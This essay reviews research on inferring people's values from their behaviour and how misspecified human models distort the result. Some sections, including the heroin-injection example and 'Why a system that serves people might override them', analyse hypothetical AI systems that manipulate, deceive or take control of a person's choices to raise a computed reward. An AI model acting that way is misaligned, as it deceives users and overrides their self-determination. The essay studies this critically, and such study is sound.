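*New wants* requires only one reward function, not separate ones for before and after the influence. The twisted reward function is fixed, but it gives different numbers to influenced and uninfluenced situations. Designing an AI to treat a person's values as fixed therefore doesn't prevent manipulation. *Heroin model*, a post about this problem, describes an AI that regards human preferences as an unchangeable historical fact and still manipulates them in practice. A fixed reward function can include the condition "wants heroin if injected with it", and an AI that believes a person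 has this reward function can satisfy her by injecting her with heroin.

A later post, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, gives numbers for a similar case. An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin if injected and a feast if not. Heroin scores 1 for pleasure and the feast scores 1/3. For enjoyment, which the post defines as pleasure that people would commonly endorse as genuine, heroin scores 0 and the feast scores 1/2. The twisted reward function uses pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise.

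If the person has the twisted reward function, the AI should inject, because that yields a reward of 1 instead of 1/2. If the person values enjoyment throughout and the injection only takes over their behaviour, the AI should leave them alone, because injecting yields 0 instead of 1/2. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, and a wrong guess lowers the reward by 1/2.

The post also mentions an explanation that the four combinations leave out, which is that the person might want opioids all along and become irrational whenever nobody injects them. This sounds absurd for heroin, but the equivalent for the saver is quite ordinary. Perhaps the volatile fund always suited her better by her own standards, but habit kept her away from it until the assistant's influence broke the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix cannot represent this explanation, because it derives the original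 reward function by assuming that she is rational when left alone. Making that assumption already means treating her behaviour before the influence as the better guide to what she wants.

### Overriding as regret

Given a decomposition that fits, Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI's action *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that reward function. They measure the regret of the AI's action *a* by comparing it with every action *b* the AI could have taken:

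Regret(a) = max over b of [ V(b) − V(a) ]

V(a) is the total reward, according to R, that the person can expect if the AI does *a* and she then follows her policy. Under *harmful override*, leaving the saver alone has no regret, because her ordinary policy is best for R. The regret of influencing her is the expected total reward of that policy minus that of the behaviour imposed on her. For the person who values enjoyment throughout, the regret of the heroin injection is 1/2 − 0, or 1/2.

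This agrees with common sense in clear cases, but the result depends on which decomposition the analyst has already chosen. Under *new wants*, the heroin injection has no regret and withholding it has a regret of 1/2, so withholding it counts as overriding the person. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the reward function can be used to detect overriding, but this is true only for someone who already knows that function. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* makes the more careful claim that the model can represent overriding but can't be used to conclude that it is happening.

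Another objection is that the AI has made the person less rational without changing her reward function. *Rationality and overriding human preferences*, a companion post, replies that behaviour which serves R badly must serve some other reward function better, so the AI is in effect forcing her to maximise that one. But every mistake serves some reward function perfectly, including when a saver accidentally types an extra zero into an order. If that is enough to show that her reward function has been replaced, there is no difference between wanting something and doing it by mistake.

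The definition also has no natural baseline, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. With the saver's original numbers, if the true chance of the prize is 0.5, the volatile fund is worth 5 to her and the steady fund 4, so she loses 1 whenever she picks the steady fund. Left alone, she does this 27% of the time, for an average loss of 0.27. If an assistant could have made her choose perfectly, an assistant that stays silent has a regret of 0.27 and, by this definition, overrides her to that extent. An assistant that raises her chance of picking the volatile fund to 88% has a regret of 0.12.

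The companion post accepts this consequence. It argues that an AI that knew what people wanted and stood by while they failed to get it would not be a success in its role. That is a sensible standard for a helper, but it measures influence poorly. An assistant that could have helped the saver but that she never opened gets the same score as one that spent an hour keeping her as bad at choosing as she already was.

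A simple fix would be to compare the AI's action with what the saver would have done without it, as the behavioural effect does. Overriding would then mean leaving her worse off, as measured by R, than she would have been without the AI. Staying silent would score zero, and raising her to 88% would count as a gain of 0.15. Someone would still have to decide what "without it" means, since a saver with no assistant might have asked a salesman at her bank.

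The repaired measure would still not account for how the AI got its result. Suppose the assistant reached 88% by telling the saver, falsely, that the chance of the prize was 0.6. The true chance is still 0.5, so the volatile fund is the better one for her, and the lie makes her choose it more often. Her average loss falls from 0.27 to 0.12, just as it would if the assistant had taught her to compare funds properly. *Lucky override* has the same problem, but worse. The AI replaced her reasoning altogether, and the regret can be zero because the outcome suits her new wants. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann say the main problem is that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

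Both posts suggest another measure, which is whether the person's behaviour after the AI's action still depends on what she wants. A merely incompetent person would behave very differently if she wanted different things, even if she always pursued them badly, while a person whose reward function has been overridden would behave the same way whatever she wanted. This measure identifies *lucky override* correctly, but it misses the lie, because a deceived saver's behaviour still depends on what she wants. If she cared less about the prize, she would buy the volatile fund less often. The measure also requires the analyst to know what a person's planner would do with wants she doesn't have, which can't be inferred from her behaviour. Under the indifferent decomposition, which fits everyone's behaviour, everyone would always count as overridden.

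A notion of self-determination would have to cover how a preference came about. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal methods of changing preferences are wrong because they interfere with autonomy, since people who were unaware of the process that caused a new preference cannot correctly understand why they have it. On this view, induced addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine.

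The formalism can include such a condition, because a reward function could assign low numbers to situations in which someone has deceived the saver. Armstrong and Mindermann's original reward function excludes this because it ignores the switch. Without that restriction, an analyst could represent a saver who minds being manipulated, but her behaviour also wouldn't determine how much she minds.

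### Why a system that serves people might override them

The appendix ends with an argument that an AI trying to maximise a person's reward function may have a reason to override it. Suppose the AI is almost sure that the saver has the original reward function R, and gives a small probability ε to the twisted one. Suppose also, for now, that she is fully rational when left alone. Leaving her alone is then worth V\*, the best possible score by R, because the two reward functions agree when the switch is off. Influencing her is worth

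ε × (best score by Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × (score by R of the behaviour that Rᵃ leads to)

The AI chooses Rᵃ. It can always choose R itself and lose nothing, but it does better if it can find a reward function that is very easy to satisfy and that the saver can pursue with little loss under R. Suppose leaving her alone scores 5, the easy reward function would score 10, and ε is 1%. The AI then does better by overriding her whenever that lowers her score under R, which represents her original wants, by less than about 0.05.

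Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. The comparison makes the danger sound greater than it is in their own model, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. The possible gain is therefore limited, and a 1% doubt can justify only a small sacrifice. A bigger worry is that the size of this doubt, ε, depends on the AI's prior. They say that any reasonable prior would make ε very low, but both reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour, so nothing the saver did could correct an AI that started with a high ε.

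An AI can gain by overriding an imperfectly rational person even when it is certain what she wants. The saver's ordinary choices earn her an average of 4.73 out of a possible 5. An AI that was certain her reward function was R and could control her behaviour would gain 0.27 by making her buy the volatile fund every time. The same holds for anyone who ever makes a mistake. Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a robot serving people's preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann present the darker side of this argument, concluding that the robot that served those preferences best would take control away from the person.

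This result describes an idealised system and is not evidence that present assistants behave this way. The AI in the model controls the saver perfectly and without penalty, and neither the AI nor her reward function gives any weight to her deciding for herself. The AI also has to be right about R. If the sign-flipped version of this decomposition is the true one, she values the steady fund more by 1 and picks the wrong fund 73% of the time. Making her buy the volatile fund every time would then lower her expected reward by 0.27 instead of raising it by that amount. Her earlier purchases fit both decompositions, and once the AI controls every purchase, her later ones no longer depend on what she wants.

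## Can a person's biases be learned from data instead of assumed?

An analyst can learn a person's biases from data, but only with some prior knowledge of what the person wants or how well they reason. The older approach is to write a particular bias into the behavioural model and estimate only its strength.

### Models of particular biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she switches to the $100. A *naive* discounter doesn't foresee this switch, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

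In their examples, a person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Perhaps she wanted doughnuts, or perhaps she preferred the café and gave in to temptation when she got close. The method uses her walk to calculate the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise in her choices. In one test, the person chose doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a detour that avoided the doughnut shop. The method gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas she appeared to prefer doughnuts under a model without time inconsistency.

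Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what the walker wanted, so they compared the method with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points, so opinion may be evenly split. Even close agreement would show only that the method and the judges share assumptions. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

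Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and often crashed. The researchers assumed that each player acted almost optimally given their own idea of the game's physics, and used an algorithm to find physics that would explain their play. The physics it found were slower than the real game's. Software then used these physics to work out where players were trying to go and steered there, and the players landed successfully significantly more often.

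This worked because Reddy and colleagues knew where the players were supposed to land. They say their algorithm could in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find. In a simulation, a method that learned rewards and beliefs together beat chance but did much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that a player who understands the physics perfectly might still crash, because planning with the real physics takes too much effort and the player uses a simplified version instead. The same estimate could therefore describe a false belief or a mental shortcut.

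A bias the analyst knows about can make a person's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* describes a simulated driver with one of four reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so her driving revealed almost nothing about which one she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her driving resolved about half of the observer's uncertainty.

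### Learning the planner itself

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can lead to false conclusions about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who explained this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour.

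They represented the planner as a *value iteration network*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action at each place on the map. Value iteration is a standard way of calculating how good each place is based on the rewards that can be reached from it. The network approximates this calculation, and training can adjust it to reproduce someone's habits. The same training procedure can also keep the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

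If the planner can be any function at all, Theorem 1 applies and the method can't work. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks, so that the planner can't be a separate list of actions for each task. This still leaves the sign-flipped twin, which fits the behaviour in every task. They tried two ways of excluding it:

- *Known rewards.* The analyst knows what the person wants in some tasks and trains the planner on those. The planner then stays fixed while the analyst infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.
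- *A near-optimal start.* The analyst knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then training adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

Both are normative assumptions, about what the person wanted in the "known" tasks or about how well she plans.

### How well it worked

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated people used six kinds of planning: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead. The overconfident planner overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended, and the underconfident one underestimated it. Each planner also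 had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve demonstrators in all.

Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of them to train the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score a method, Shah and colleagues gave its inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured how much true reward that planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

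The table keeps the paper's column names. The figures for all twelve demonstrators come from the paper, and the other two columns are averages calculated from its results, one for the demonstrators without noise and one for those with noise.

| Column name | What the method assumes | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The person always plans optimally | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
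| Boltzmann | The person is Boltzmann rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | Rewards are known in some tasks | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Joint w/ init | The planner starts near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Joint w/o init | One planner for all tasks, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| VI | The person plans optimally (exact planner instead of a network) | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But for demonstrators without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network with a fixed assumption of optimality, even though five of those six demonstrators had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reached the best square. An optimal planner given the correct location of the best square can go there and stay, so errors about the other rewards barely lower the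 score.

Learning helped most with demonstrators who were both noisy and hyperbolic. The known-rewards method scored about 99% for both the naive and the sophisticated kind, compared with 77% and 75% for the Boltzmann assumption. But for the noisy overconfident demonstrator it scored only 79%, five points below the Boltzmann assumption, despite having 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn from.

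### Good predictions from the wrong values

The 2.6% result came from training the planner and the rewards together without a near-optimal start. Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly predicted the demonstrator's action in new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places. For the optimal demonstrator, the method without the near-optimal start was right 72.4% of the time, versus 63.6% for the method with it. The method without that start was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators, although its inferred rewards were almost useless to an optimal planner.

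The exact planner had the opposite problem. It recovered 98.1% of the optimal demonstrator's reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. Random guessing among the five possible actions would get 20%. Shah and colleagues note that a square often has several equally good actions, which makes high accuracy difficult. That can't explain the whole gap, because the other methods had to predict the same demonstrators.

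A likely explanation is that the best predictor's planner and rewards adapted to each other during training. The rewards would then contain useful information, but in a form that only that planner could use. The predictor probably didn't ignore rewards altogether, since it then couldn't have predicted where a demonstrator was heading in a new grid. It also doesn't seem to have simply learned the true rewards with their signs flipped, since an optimal planner following those should have gone to the worst squares and scored far below zero.

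Here the decomposition with the worse rewards predicted new behaviour better, so an analyst can't choose between decompositions by checking which one predicts best.

### Whether approximation is the main obstacle

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their main evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, the version with the near-optimal start, but their table lists that figure under "Coord w/ init", a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. "Joint w/ init", which matches their description of Algorithm 2, scored 88.5%. Whichever figure is right, the networks scored roughly 10 to 12 points below the exact planner.

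The conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise, but not across the whole table. Without noise, the exact planner averaged 96%, and learning gained nothing over assuming optimality. Across the whole table, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, below both learned planners and the Boltzmann assumption. It scored only 8.7% for the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident demonstrators because its calculations, though exact, treated random slips as deliberate choices.

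For noisy demonstrators, the known-rewards method averaged 92%, so a perfect planner could have added at most 8 points. Learning had already gained about that much over the Boltzmann assumption, and far more over the assumption of optimality. A direct test would compare the learned network with an exact planner that has the right bias and the right amount of noise, but the table doesn't include that comparison. *Human irrationality* repeats the verdict that the benefit of learning was very limited, which describes only the noise-free half of the results well. Real people are rarely free of noise, and we don't have 7,000 tasks in which we know exactly what a person wants.

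### Recent work on bias and reward

Larger datasets have not removed the need to assume a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices, and finds that both fields assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. Its model had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It describes preferences in far more detail than earlier work could, but its estimates still depend on assuming that travellers choose rationally.

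Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect a bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results as she perceives them. For example, if a saver's fund rises in half of all months but she mistakes one in five of its falls for a rise, she will behave exactly like an unbiased saver whose fund rises in 60% of months. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell the two savers apart from their choices, however many the observer sees. This holds for any *static* bias, meaning one that distorts results in the same way whatever the user already believes.

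Confirmation bias is different because it depends on existing beliefs. A biased saver who is sure that the fund is good explains away its losses. An observer can test for the bias by making the fund fail several times in a row, since an unbiased saver will give up on it and a biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, an observer could identify the type from the saver's next choice after 16 forced failures about 95% of the time, if both types were equally common. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive with real users, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

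This work shows that an experiment can sometimes reveal a bias that watching might miss. Whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias is still an open question. The result also relies on more prior knowledge than the title suggests. The observer knows which two types of user are possible, and both types want their choices to succeed. The test separates a distorted view of the evidence from an accurate one, but it does not cover savers who want different things.

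*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook part of a task when showing a robot what to do. The robot draws their attention to what the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects more demonstrations. The model gives each set its own rationality parameters but assumes the same reward function for both. If a person acts differently after the robot has spoken to her, the difference is therefore modeled as a change in attention, never as a change in what she wants.

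### When the AI may have changed the planner

That assumption is reasonable for someone who forgot to show the robot something. If we made it about the saver and her AI assistant, we would be assuming from the start that the assistant had not changed her values. If we instead assumed a single planner, as Shah and colleagues do, we would attribute every change in her behaviour to her rewards.

Suppose an analyst gives the saver some tasks with known rewards before she talks to the assistant, and correctly estimates her reliability, β. If she buys the volatile fund more often after the conversation, the analyst can use the estimate to rule out a change in reliability only if the assistant did not change her planner. If the assistant taught her to compare funds more carefully, the estimate is out of date, and an analyst who still relied on it would mistake better reasoning for a change in her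 wants, beliefs or options.

Shah and colleagues consider a single planner a strong assumption even when no AI is involved. They think it is reasonable for variations of the same task, but expect people to have different biases in different tasks. Choosing a fund alone and choosing one after twenty minutes of conversation may be too different for the assumption to hold. A related weakness affects a method that starts from the assumption that the saver plans almost optimally. If the assistant hurried her into choosing badly, the method would tend to attribute some of her new mistakes to new wants. To use the earlier planner safely, the analyst would have to check it again after the conversation, for example by repeating the tasks with known rewards.

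## How much does a slightly wrong model of the person distort the inferred values?

No behavioural model matches a real person exactly, whether an analyst writes it by hand or learns it from data. Analysts could tolerate a small mismatch and keep improving their models if it caused only a small error in the inferred values. But if it could cause a large error, a better model might not give a better answer. Researchers have proved that the error stays small under some assumptions about what the person might want, and that it can be large under others.

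Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state the problem precisely. The person has a true reward function R\* and a real planner g, so an observer sees the policy g(R\*). The analyst assumes a behavioural model f and looks for a reward function R that fits, meaning that f(R) = g(R\*). The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

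- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Whatever the person wants, the analyst's answer is then within ε of it.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is also at most ε. This excludes models that would give bad answers about people who really did follow them, and that are right about g only by luck.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the analyst never sees behaviour that the model treats as impossible.
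- f and g are different.

The conditions apply to every reward function under consideration, so a single failure is enough to show that a model is not robust.

### Why closeness means ranking policies alike

The numerical difference between two reward functions can overstate or understate how much they differ in the advice they support. An analyst who infers the saver's rewards correctly but on a different scale can have a large numerical error and still give her the right advice. If the volatile fund is worth 0.001 to her and the steady fund 0, an analyst who infers 0 for the volatile fund and 0.001 for the steady one is off by only 0.001 on each but would recommend the wrong fund.

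Skalse and Abate therefore compare how two reward functions rank policies. They use a measure called STARC, which first removes the three kinds of difference that cannot affect the ranking: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, giving some of it earlier or later with exact compensation for discounting, and dividing it differently among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. STARC then scores the remaining difference from 0, when the two functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions score about 0.5.

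The whole ranking of policies matters because the best policy may not be available to the assistant. If the STARC distance is small and the assistant switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks higher, any loss to the person is small compared with the difference between the best and worst policies for her.

### What the standard models tolerate

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), applies two yes-or-no tests to the inferred reward function: whether it has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies the same way. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no misspecification under either test. Even when that assumption is correct, a person's best choice doesn't show how she ranks the alternatives.

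Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more. It identifies the best policies correctly for any planner that takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. The saver's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as she still makes the right choice most often in every situation. She breaks this condition if panic usually makes her sell in a falling market when holding would serve her better.

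Boltzmann rationality can recover the full ranking with a wrong value of β, the reliability parameter, but tolerates no other error. A person's choices depend on β multiplied by their rewards, so a wrong β multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and doesn't change their order. The ranking can be wrong if β varies between situations, as it would if an investor compared funds carefully in calm markets and carelessly in falling ones. The forward-looking version of Boltzmann choice, which rewards a person for randomness, likewise tolerates only an error in how much randomness it assumes.

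### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter so much

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor, or weight on the next period, can't be sure of identifying even the best policies correctly. Their 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct answer, as they had presumed it would. However small the error in the factor, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and for almost any behavioural model with ordinary discounting.

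The proof uses rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose the saver's real discount factor is 0.89, and joining a savings plan gives her a thrill worth 890 now and a disappointment worth −1,000 next year. These add up to zero under her own discounting, so she behaves as if the plan had neither effect. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.9 gets a total of −10. If joining is instead unpleasant, at −890, and brings relief worth 1,000 next year, her behaviour is still the same, but the analyst's total is +10.

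Both versions produce the same behaviour, so the analyst has to draw the same conclusion from each, even though at a factor of 0.9 one counts against the plan and the other in its favour. If the rewards are large enough, this difference outweighs everything else the saver cares about, and the two reward functions rank policies in almost opposite ways. An inferred reward function halfway between them is still at a distance of about 0.5 from each.

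A similar argument applies to the *transition model*, which specifies how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If the saver acts on her own beliefs about the odds, the analyst's transition model has to match those beliefs. Suppose she thinks the volatile fund has a 50% chance of paying its prize, and the fund is worth 5 to her on average. She could value a payout at 100 and a failure at −90, or a payout at −90 and a failure at 100. If the analyst assumes a 60% chance instead, the fund is worth 24 in the first case and −14 in the second. The steady fund is worth 4, so the volatile fund ranks above it in the first case and below it in the second.

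It is plausible that a saver doesn't want her fund to fail, but this is still an assumption about her wants, and the size of the error depends heavily on it. If the analyst knows that failure is worth 0 to her, a total of 5 implies a prize worth 10 at the correct chance of 50% and 8.3 at the assumed 60%, which is a modest error. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could remove some of their negative results. In the simplest case, where only one event in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But it is hard to be sure that the true reward function is among those the analyst allows.

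### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Analysts also have to estimate a policy from a limited number of choices, so their estimate is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to all small errors of this kind exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They also show that no *continuous* model, such as Boltzmann rationality, has this property for any ε below 1, whatever the size of the error in the policy. A model is continuous if a small change in the rewards causes only a small change in behaviour.

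For example, with β at 1, the saver picks the volatile fund 50.5% of the time if it is worth 0.02 more to her than the steady fund, and 49.5% if it is worth 0.02 less. An error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred ranking. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't solve the problem, since the funds could be worth 100.02 and 100.

This failure is less alarming than the theorem suggests. A saver who barely prefers one fund loses almost nothing by getting the other. STARC still gives the mistake the highest possible score because it measures her loss relative to the difference between her best and worst outcomes, however small that difference is.

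### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a person's wants by a set of parameters θ, and the analyst estimates θ by finding the setting that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the behavioural model by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

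The first theorem from Hong and colleagues is as pessimistic as any result in Skalse and Abate. It covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any level of model error, however small, there is a person whose behaviour stays within that error in every situation, but whose wants the analyst gets so wrong that the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by taking the assumed model and sharply raising the probability of the recorded actions. The overall divergence stays small because each of those actions is a tiny part of a continuous range. They consider such a person too contrived to worry about in practice.

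Their second theorem assumes *strong log-concavity*, which means roughly that an action that loses favour as θ rises never regains it. As the saver comes to care more about growth, for example, she may move from the steady fund to the volatile one, but she doesn't later move back. If this holds for both the person and the assumed model, and a constant c measures how strongly it holds, then on average

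(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the model and the person)

The divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets. The bound is linear in the squared error, though Hong and colleagues describe it only as linear. With c at 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the error in θ to 0.2, and halving the divergence only lowers that limit to about 0.14.

They also derive an upper limit on the divergence a wrong discount factor can cause, proportional to the gap between the wrong factor and the true one. But the limit is very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 3.6. That is more than the divergence between a fair coin and a model that gives heads one chance in a thousand.

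The experiments are better evidence that ordinary errors can be harmless. In three small gridworlds, a simulated walker could go past squares of lava to a distant goal, whose value the analyst had to infer, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. The walker either underestimated the risk of slipping or was too impatient, and the analyst assumed neither bias. In Lunar Lander, the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who either misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In both settings, small errors in the model were associated with small errors in the estimate.

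Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate their pooled flights. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers treated this policy as the true human and moved the assumed model towards it in steps, starting from a near-optimal pilot. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the model got closer. However, each step mixed more of the true policy into the model, whereas an analyst improving a model of a real person might fix one error and introduce another. Every test also had only one unknown number to infer.

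### What survives on each side

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work. The first is that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, which may not reflect how the reward functions rank policies. This is a serious problem for the theorem, and Hong and colleagues themselves note that in some environments a small difference between reward functions would lead to a large loss. It matters less for the Lunar Lander experiment, where the parameter is the position of the landing pad and a small error means aiming slightly to one side.

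The second objection is that Hong and colleagues assume only one value of θ fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They do this deliberately because they treat ambiguity as a separate question. But the savings plan example, with its thrill and disappointment, depends on this ambiguity, since several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. The hopeful theorem and the pessimistic ones are compatible because they allow for different ranges of possible wants.

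Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. That is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues explain the condition intuitively and give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. But they don't provide a way to check the condition for a real person, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

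The main weakness on the other side is that Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case. They show that an analyst has no guarantee of accuracy, not that the analyst will usually be wrong. An analyst who allows almost any reward in any situation has no protection against a slight error in the model. An analyst who estimates a single quantity, and has good reason to think nothing else is unknown, can expect an error roughly in proportion to the model's, but neither result provides that reason.

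Simulations in *Human irrationality* show the average case rather than the worst case. When the observer treated a biased simulated person as Boltzmann rational, its estimate of the person's values could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a walker goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to her.

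An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is consistent with the theorem on discount factors, because the random environments in these tests allowed only 64 reward functions, none with huge rewards that cancel out over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept the simulations as evidence that wrong models can cause large errors and that better models reduce them.

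### Mistakes about what the person could choose

An analyst can understand how a person reasons and still be wrong about the options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive bag in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer bag with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

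Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four gridworlds. A person showed the robot the best route among those open to her, while the robot assumed a different set of routes. For each kind of mistake, the table shows the average regret over 24 trials, relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistaken robot happened to do better.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
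|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes partly from extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In an example of this kind, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The other routes the robot imagines are all shorter and have even less lava, so it concludes that she likes long routes and lava, the opposite of her real preferences.

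The first two rows mirror each other. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one changes only the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which is reasonable if the person could choose the best one. But the peanut buyer could not, and in her case the larger set causes the error. She saw only one bag, so her purchase isn't evidence of which one she prefers, yet the robot treats it as a rejection of the other.

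### When an AI changes someone's patience

These papers all consider a person who decides in the same way throughout. The examples below extend their results to an AI that changes how someone decides, which was not tested in any of the papers.

Suppose a person can either take a good now that she values at 10 or wait a year for one that she values at 15. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the delayed good is worth 7.5 to her now and she takes the immediate one. An AI system then makes her more patient, raising her discount factor to 0.9 without changing how much she values either good. The delayed good is now worth 13.5, so she waits.

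An analyst knows that the immediate good is worth 10 to the person and assumes that her discount factor is always 0.9. Before the AI's influence, the person would not wait, so the delayed good must have been worth less than about 11.1 to her (10 / 0.9). Afterwards she did wait, so it must be worth more than that. The analyst concludes that the AI made her value the delayed good more, but her values did not change. Assuming a factor of 0.5 would lead to the same mistake, with a value below 20 before and above 20 after. Any other constant factor would too, because the model allows only her values to change.

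If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she waits 7.6% of the time before the influence and 97% afterwards. From these rates, the analyst calculates that the delayed good was worth 8.3 to her before and 15 afterwards, a false rise of 80%. The second figure is correct because her discount factor really is 0.9 by then. A model can therefore describe the person perfectly after the influence and still be wrong about how she changed.

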